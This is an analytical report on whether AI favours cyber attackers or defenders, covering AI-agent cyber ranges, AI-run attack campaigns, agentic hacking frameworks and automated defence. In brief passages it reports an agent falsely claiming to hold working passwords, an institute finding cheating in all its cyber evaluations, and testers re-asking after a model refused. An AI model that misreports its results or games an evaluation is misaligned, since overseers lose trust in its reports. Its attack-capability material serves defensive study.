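Ordinary cybersecurity tests might not reveal that a vision model confuses a bus with a tank. DARPA started its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to fill this gap. It aims to build an exemplary "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will run repeated exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield conditions, developing new methods of attack as it goes. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says he wants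 to learn what happens when an enemy combines several attacks. For example, an enemy might jam a drone's link to make it rely on its camera, and then deceive the camera.

SABER could settle much of the argument about laboratory results by publishing how often each attack worked, at what distance and against which sensors. However, the Pentagon would have good reason to keep those figures secret. Proposals for the 24-month programme were due in May 2025, so it is unlikely to finish before mid-2027. It targets systems that could enter service within one to three years, and some may enter service before the red team finishes.

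## Whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage

By December 2026, AI had made familiar kinds of attack faster and cheaper, and the best models could break into a well-secured simulated network without human help. Defenders can use the same models, so this alone does not show that attackers benefit more.

### What an advantage means

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell University, argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that sweeping claims that cyberspace favours attackers are misguided. She defines the balance by comparing what each side gains from an operation, minus its costs, so the balance can vary with the opponents and the target.

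Slayton thought that these costs depend mainly on how skilfully an organisation manages complicated technology. Attackers had done well mostly because many organisations ran their defences badly and because stealing a file is a simple goal. Causing precise physical damage is much harder. She estimated that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Both sides probably valued the outcome so highly that cost hardly affected their decisions, so expense may not deter a state from attacking a target it cares about.

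If skill is the main constraint on attackers and defenders, AI matters because it can replace some of it. A gang that could never hire an expert hacker and a small waterworks that could never hire an expert defender can now both pay for something similar by the token. The waterworks has the harder job because it must automate its defence without breaking its own pumps.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, uses simple models of ground invasions and of attacks that exploit software flaws. In both, when the two sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. A small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader with a few more troops finds a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border. AI that makes each side's hackers more productive may have a similar effect to extra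 investment.

### An example with 100 flaws

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with chance *x*, and defenders find and fix it first with the same chance *x*. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not fixed is

100 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Better AI raises *x* for both sides. In the last column of the table, 30 of the flaws can never be patched, perhaps because they are in old industrial controllers whose manufacturer has closed. All the numbers are illustrative.

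| Chance *x* | Open to attack if all can be patched | Open to attack if 30 cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 |

If every flaw can be patched, the system becomes less safe and then safer as AI improves. If 30 flaws cannot be patched, the later improvement nearly disappears. If half the flaws were unpatchable, the number open to attack would keep rising until *x* = 1, so better AI would never help this defender on balance.

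Counting flaws can also make the later stage look safer than it is. With nine flaws open on average, the chance that none is open is less than one in 10,000. *x* would have to reach about 0.993 for an even chance that none is open. But one flaw is seldom enough for an intrusion, and an attacker who needs to exploit several in sequence may be blocked well before every flaw is fixed.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently also matters. Two sides that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which gives whoever looks first a large advantage. This is why CSIS wants defenders to use new models before rivals catch up.

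Finding a flaw also creates a temporary danger, because the patch and its public description show attackers what to exploit on unpatched machines. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* mentions a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, given such descriptions, exploited 87 percent of the vulnerabilities tested. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to bring a "patch wave", a rush of fixes for flaws that have built up over years. Organisations that install the fixes quickly will gain, but slower ones may be worse off than if the flaws had not been found.

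*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, reviews arguments that go beyond AI's ability to find software flaws. AI also changes what software there is to attack, how quickly defenders can harden it, what happens after an intruder gets in, who has a reason to attack, and how states behave in a crisis. Some of these changes favour attackers and others favour defenders, so a model's score at finding flaws is not enough to determine which side has the advantage.

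### "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most informative public tests. It gives a model a goal on a cyber range and lets it work alone. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's experts planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them in a chain.

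In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also gives models shorter tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of the tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. These figures are less precise than they look, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and AISI had timed people on just over a third of all the tasks.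 The newest models solved nearly all the longest tasks, so the suite can no longer measure their limits.

The ranges made attacks easier because the model started with access to the network, no security team was watching, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Completing a range therefore shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a neglected network. How the model completes it also matters, because AISI said in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

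### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, without the planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete way through.

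The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate groups of accounts and machines, for corporate staff, management and research. The company's defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. The model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no password for it. It must recover the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to take control of the research group's Windows computers.

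AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The table adds details from the technical report.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

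Nobody told the models how to proceed. AISI says that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. The designers knew of no route, so a list of known techniques would not have been enough.

The test still differed from a real attack in many ways, and not all of them helped the models.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the result |
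|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, responded to alarms | Made success much easier |
| A router error let models reach protected internal services from the start | Made success easier |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off | Made success easier |
| The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Probably made success easier |
| OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off | Made success easier than for an ordinary customer |
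| The only goal was one password hash | Easier than long espionage or sabotage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old leftover systems | Could help or hinder |
| The internet was off | Probably made success harder |
| No person guided the model, and AISI did not use the best possible tools or budget | Made success harder |

The router error matters more than most of these. The designers meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but the error let them skip that stage. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI comparing the result to "assumed compromise", a kind of test that begins after an intruder has got in. The models still had no login credentials. AISI plans to correct the error and run the test from both outside and inside the network.

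### What an active defender would change

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Zero Energy had no security team. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody was there to notice an alarm, disconnect a computer or change a password. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

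An outside test suggests that evasion is a weak point. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 percent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion it scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could threaten real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

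A model can become harder to stop by finishing its attack sooner, even if it becomes no stealthier. If a security team has a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, the intruder's chance of lasting *t* hours is 0.9ᵗ.

| Run on Zero Energy | Hours needed | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | 20% |
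| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 | 57% |

The 10 percent is an assumed figure, and a real team would get better at spotting the intruder as it produced more detectable activity. But the calculation shows why AISI's result and Irregular's are compatible. The time needed fell by almost two thirds between the two Astra models, so a defender who reacts at the same pace as before would stop far fewer attacks.

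OpenAI rates both Astra models at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This rating seems to conflict with Irregular's finding, most likely because "hardened" covers everything from a carefully configured office network to a system with nearly every weakness removed.

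Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, because the NCSC often sees weaker security in practice than Zero Energy had. A military command with an alert security team should be much harder to break into than Zero Energy, but many of its small suppliers are probably easier.

### The first attacks run largely by AI

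The best-known case of a state using an agent to attack is still the Claude Code campaign of November 2025, by a Chinese group that Anthropic called GTG-1002. The agent identified targets, found and exploited vulnerabilities, and collected passwords, while people stepped in at fewer than seven critical decision points, according to TechRadar. Anthropic also reported that the agent sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. A human had to check its results, which slowed the operation.

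That case involved one capable group and one company's product, but in 2026 the tools became available to almost anyone. Agentic offensive frameworks such as ARTEX, PentAGI and Cairn began as tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses. Each framework supplies agents and hacking tools, and the user connects it to a language model they choose.

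A developer called "Autumn-27" published ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, on GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, saying it was only for authorised testing, but other people had already made copies and a commercial version. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The targets included defence, energy, government and telecommunications organisations.

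iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several campaigns:

- Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers China-aligned, used ARTEX after compromising customers of ConnectWise, an IT company. It tried to get into more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that it had compromised.
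- Vapor Panda, which the security company CrowdStrike describes as a Chinese espionage group, targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine.
- A Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records.

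NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* makes clear that the FBI's figure of 2,250 organisations counts those the ConnectWise attackers tried to sign in to, although some reports say they gained access to all of them. The attackers are known to have succeeded against about 7 percent of these targets, and Vapor Panda against about 4 percent of its own. Investigators may find more victims, but the two groups' known victims already total 171. Attackers who can run hundreds of attempts at once can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

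### Switzerland, Italy and the alerts of November

In late November, Switzerland confirmed the country's first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, including two of the three against critical infrastructure operators, although The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruption. The Swiss cybersecurity agency has named neither the victims nor the attackers. In its first notice, two days before the figures came out, the agency said that the agents had succeeded in every case known by then.

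The four-out-of-five figure does not measure how often AI attacks succeed, because companies came forward voluntarily, and one that found an intruder in its systems had much more reason to do so than one whose firewall had blocked some odd traffic. The two Chinese campaigns give a better idea of the success rate, because investigators counted targets as well as victims.

Italy's national incident response team observed AI agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. The agents switched methods within seconds when one failed, and each action on its own looked like normal traffic. This makes them harder to catch with rules that block particular commands.

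On 30 November CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its own alert. According to MeriTalk, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks in federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. It did not say how many incidents there were or name the agencies affected.

Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* explains that agentic frameworks currently sacrifice stealth for speed. An attack may set off many alarms and still be over before anyone decides how to respond. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour.

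### What is known about the attack on Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people in Britain, detected an incident on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took some online services offline as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed that someone had deliberately attacked it in "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal. The department had found no evidence of stolen personal data but was still investigating.

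AI's role in the attack is much less certain. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not named a tool, a method or an attacker, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding. Some reports have since called the attack an AI-powered hack without qualification.

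A prime minister has access to intelligence that the public does not, so his statement is some evidence. But "enabled" could describe an agent that ran the whole attack or a person who used a chatbot to write a script. Until investigators say which, the case shows that an attack can make a government department shut down its own services, but it tells us very little about how well AI agents attack.

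### The case for doubting that much has changed

Sceptics can point to the agencies' own findings. CISA says the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC agrees that the weaknesses are old ones, such as default passwords, login details left in published code, and badly configured servers. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC found in its annual review that no use of AI it had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible.

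That review covered September 2025 to August 2026, when the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. But the NCSC says a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks began in September 2026, so the review ends just before the rise that the sceptics doubt.

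Nobody has published a good measure of the rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites the security company Infrawatch's count of 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. Researchers found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles in early November. The Swiss agency says the number of attack tools freely reachable online nearly doubled after October. These figures all count tools, some of which belong to legitimate testers. Investigators who have just learned to recognise ARTEX will also attribute more attacks to it than they would have in August.

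The sceptics are probably right that AI has not given real attackers new methods, but it could still change the balance, because old methods become more dangerous when they cost less. Suppose each attempt at an attack takes $20,000 of skilled labour and one in 20 succeeds. The attacker must gain $400,000 from each success to break even. If an agent does the work for $200 with the same success rate, the break-even gain falls to $4,000, and thousands more organisations become worth attacking.

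Roth makes a similar argument. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automatic scans. It is now practical for an agent to read a small company's old code and search for its forgotten web pages, so being obscure no longer protects anyone.

The 100-flaw example gives the same result if the two sides' chances differ. Suppose attackers used to find 30 percent of an organisation's 100 weaknesses and the organisation fixed 30 percent first, leaving 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 open to attack. If agents raise the attackers' share to 90 percent and the organisation carries on as before, the number triples to 63, even though there are no new kinds of weakness. Default passwords are easy to change, so the organisation could also reduce the number without AI.

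For armed forces, attacks that take fewer resources matter most at the edges of the supply chain. The FBI found ARTEX particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, and at using links between organisations to move from a poorly defended vendor to a better defended customer. A parts manufacturer with 30 employees, which a foreign intelligence service might once have overlooked, now has to expect the same kind of scrutiny as a large defence contractor.

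In its annual review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure in the UK by 2028. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that attackers can demand payment to restore it. The forecast includes attacks in which AI plays only a part, so it could come true even if no agent ever runs an attack alone.

### How soon open-weight models will catch up

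A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, and can refuse requests and ban users. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because a hostile state can remove any safeguards and run the model on its own computers. Until open models match the best closed ones, defenders may therefore have better tools than many attackers.

In the summer of 2026, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open model with the closed models that perform about as well and counts the months between their releases. On short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

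The results for the longer attack are less certain because AISI had only a few ranges, and a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than a closed model that was seven months old and had not been the best even when it came out.

Open models are also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

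In his post on Zero Energy, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh puts the gap between open and closed models at four to six months and concludes that open models will probably match the cyber abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. OpenAI released Astra in mid-November, so AISI's wider range of four to seven months gives a date between mid-March and mid-June.

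That date depends on open models matching the latest jump as quickly as they matched smaller ones. AISI warned that its figures could not predict how quickly open models would match even Mythos and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have since surpassed both. In July, a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading US closed models on cyber tasks. The gap could widen again if the best models improve faster than others can match them.

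Attackers are already using less capable models, however. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. A cheap model can find a default password. Open models as capable as Astra would help attackers more against the better-defended networks that ARTEX's users now mostly fail to enter.

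Earlier in 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate called the assumption that hostile actors will lag by many months "no longer safe", partly because researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of the discoveries demonstrated by Mythos. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it because the researchers may already know where to look, but a newly published patch gives attackers much the same help.

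## Whether defences can be built and automated in time

If Haigh's forecast is right, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Defenders already use AI to find flaws in their own software, but attackers can still exploit those flaws until someone patches the affected machines.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In November 2026 the security company Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, which runs programs written in the Java language. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, certain malformed text makes a server write 64 bytes into its memory where it should write two at most. An attacker can build on that error to read secrets and eventually run commands. Suppose Transcom's flight-booking system runs on an affected server. The repair has six steps:

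1. **Checking.** Someone has to show that the error is a real vulnerability. This was difficult for Java4Shell, because the attacker cannot choose what the extra bytes contain.
2. **Writing the patch.** Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. This one leaked, so Calif went public early on 17 November, and Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes that afternoon. They had presumably begun work on them before the leak.
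3. **Finding the affected machines.** Transcom has to look for every copy of the Java runtime, including copies packed inside other applications. Scanners that check a program's libraries miss this flaw. Only servers with certain newer Intel and AMD processors have it.
4. **Testing.** A patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) recalls that Microsoft's April update could put some servers into a restart loop.
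5. **Installing.** Staff replace the software, which may mean taking bookings offline for a while.
6. **Working around it.** If Transcom can't update yet, it can switch off the vulnerable part of Java with a setting. Many older devices have no such option. SonicWall, for example, told customers in November to replace its Gen 6 firewalls immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

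The patch took an afternoon to release, but the later steps can take months. An official at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, said that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine, *#DEFCON*). Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack.

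The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday. Microsoft bundles many fixes together so administrators don't have to install each one separately, but a larger bundle is more likely to break something.

CISA helps organisations choose what to fix first by listing flaws that attackers have already exploited. Only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws registered in 2026 were on the list by mid-November. Federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline. They had three days to fix a November flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to machines remotely. The deadlines don't bind power companies or the armed forces. CISA lost many of its staff in the federal job cuts of 2025, which left fewer people to help organisations that fall behind.

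### The steps AI has made faster

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, tested whether AI could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The table draws on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and takes its spending figures from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

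| Measure in the final | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Found by the seven systems combined | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by the seven systems combined | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |
| Total spending on computing and language models | $359,000 |

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Older reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.

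The $152 is the cost per task, and a task could be repairing a flaw, proving that one existed or assessing a bug report. Dividing the total spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw, which is still cheap for fixing a serious flaw, even though the total includes seven teams' work on the same software.

CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 real flaws in software written in Java, but none of the six real flaws in software written in C. Much of the software in operating systems and industrial equipment is written in C.

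Newer models have also made it faster to prepare to search for flaws. In less than a day, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. They estimated that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. They still reviewed every finding themselves, because the models also produced many false alarms (OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026)).

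Testing is harder to shorten. In October, Trail of Bits found 21 regressions (changes that broke something that had worked before) in more than 130 patches that projects had already accepted, or roughly one for every six patches. The company, which was assessing its own process, said none of them broke a security protection. The count doesn't show that AI-assisted patches are worse than human ones, but installing such patches untested on a military booking system would be unsafe.

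Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers choose whether to install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Customers with a good test laboratory gain time by installing early, but those without one take on more risk.

### How many flaws the early-access programmes have fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. About 50 organisations took part at first. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The first group found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, but Anthropic did not say how many the group had fixed.

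There are better figures for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans it with Mythos and other Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. These are the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
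| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12 percent. Some of the others will never need a patch, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and some of those will be mistaken. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. But the patches protect only users who have installed them.

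The true number may be lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Although this is only one project, it shows how much work unchecked reports can create.

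According to VulnCheck, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September. The count rose by 208 over the next one to two months. At that pace, maintainers would need roughly two to four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, and new reports keep arriving.

The main constraint is how quickly maintainers can patch flaws. A serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). Some projects move much faster; the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, fixed eight problems within hours, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

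OpenAI's Daybreak programme tries to reduce maintainers' work by paying experts to write patches as well as reports. Its open-source project, Patch the Planet, had 1,995 findings on 25 October. The experts had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466 of them (Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026)). That is 23 percent of the findings, nearly twice Glasswing's share of reported flaws, though the comparison is rough because the two programmes count different things. A maintainer can usually deal with a tested patch more quickly than with a report alone.

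OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, has since added to the flaws that need patching. OpenAI said in November that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a cost of $1.2 million for this search, or almost $1,300 per flaw, and a claim that the owners had patched all of them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* makes the more modest claim that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

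Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using a public Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI claims in *Daybreak* (2026) that people marked 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and that software judged over 500,000 to be fixed. It does not give the total number of findings, so readers cannot calculate what share was fixed.

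An armed force could repair software in weeks if it wrote the software itself and has the staff. It has to wait for suppliers and volunteers to repair everything else.

### Chismon's argument about live systems

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in a September blog post that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (summarised in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

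Attackers get a clear signal of success: an exploit either works or fails, so an agent can try a thousand versions and keep the one that works. A defender who tightens a firewall rule and then sees no intrusion can't tell whether the rule stopped an attack or nobody tried.

The second is the harm that mistakes can do. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, and a bad patch can cut off every employee who works remotely. Someone has to weigh that risk and answer for the result. Chismon wrote that a company's board might see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that the board can confront the defenders.

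He proposes deciding whether to automate an action based on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table gives illustrative ratings for four examples on these criteria.

| Action | Reach | Impact of a mistake | Criticality of the system | Predictability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a threat report for an analyst | One reader | Small | Low | Fairly high | Easy |
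| Block one outside address for ten minutes | One connection | Usually small | Varies | High | Easy |
| Disconnect Transcom's booking server | Whole command | Large | High | Low | Easy to reconnect, but missed flights are lost |
| Patch every pump controller at a waterworks | Whole plant | Very large | High | Low | Difficult |

The first reason is weaker when defenders work on a copy of their software, because an agent can run an exploit there, write a patch and check that the exploit no longer works. This check gives defenders as clear a signal as any attacker gets, and the AI Cyber Challenge relied on it. But a patch that stops the exploit can still break other parts of the software, as the 21 regressions show.

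Chismon's second reason is harder to answer. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute reach a similar conclusion in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026). They argue that one person can automate an attack with little infrastructure, while an organisation that automates its defence has to integrate the agent with its systems, validate it and coordinate many people.

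### When an automatic response is worth the risk

Waiting for a human also has a cost, because an agent may finish its attack before anyone reads the alarm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage that acting at once would prevent, and *F* the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is better on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

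*p* > *F* / (*D* + *F*)

The costs in this table are invented.

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false (*F*) | Damage prevented if it is real (*D*) | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one laptop | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Disconnect the booking server | $400,000 | $600,000 | 40% |
| Shut down a power station's controls | $20 million | $5 million | 80% |

An agent should disconnect a laptop on slight suspicion, but it needs much stronger evidence before disconnecting a power station. The evidence needed also depends on how easily the disconnection can be reversed. If staff can reconnect the booking server within minutes, a false alarm might cost only $20,000, and the threshold for disconnecting it falls from 40 percent to about 3 percent.

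This is the best argument for automated defence, and it fits Chismon's tests, since it favours small actions that are easy to undo. Its weakness is that nobody knows *p* very accurately. We can't work out *p* from the 90 percent detection rate of the Army's monitoring platform without also knowing the false-alarm rate. Dotterrer and colleagues add that agents trained through simulated attacks choose well among quick responses, such as firewall changes, but struggle on networks unlike those they trained on.

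### What Britain and the US Army are building

Britain's NCSC is developing Cyber Shield with the government's science and technology department to identify and respond to cyber risks across the country, according to Futurescot. Computer Weekly describes a plan in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against them, possibly without human intervention. The project would cover government networks and critical infrastructure.

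Automated defence is still mostly a plan. Chismon, whose agency, the NCSC, is building Cyber Shield, says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. The NCSC intends to publish a research agenda on the problem. Until there are answers, he advises organisations to start with low-risk uses and keep improving their security by traditional means.

The US Army already uses AI agents. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about eight to ten people, who created and trained their first agents in about 45 days. By August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop. People still make every decision that carries risk.

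Project Griffin is supposed to go further. The Army wants an agent system that reads data from its network sensors and responds to attacks, at first within limits set by human operators. DefenseScoop reports seven kinds of response, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The requirements include:

- confidence thresholds, adjustable by administrators, that determine which responses the system may use
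- a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds
- an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have triggered
- a complete record of every action

The thresholds resemble the calculation above. The undo function reduces the harm from a false alarm but can't reverse all of it. Removing a mistaken firewall block, for example, restores the connection, but a unit may already have gone hours without supply messages.

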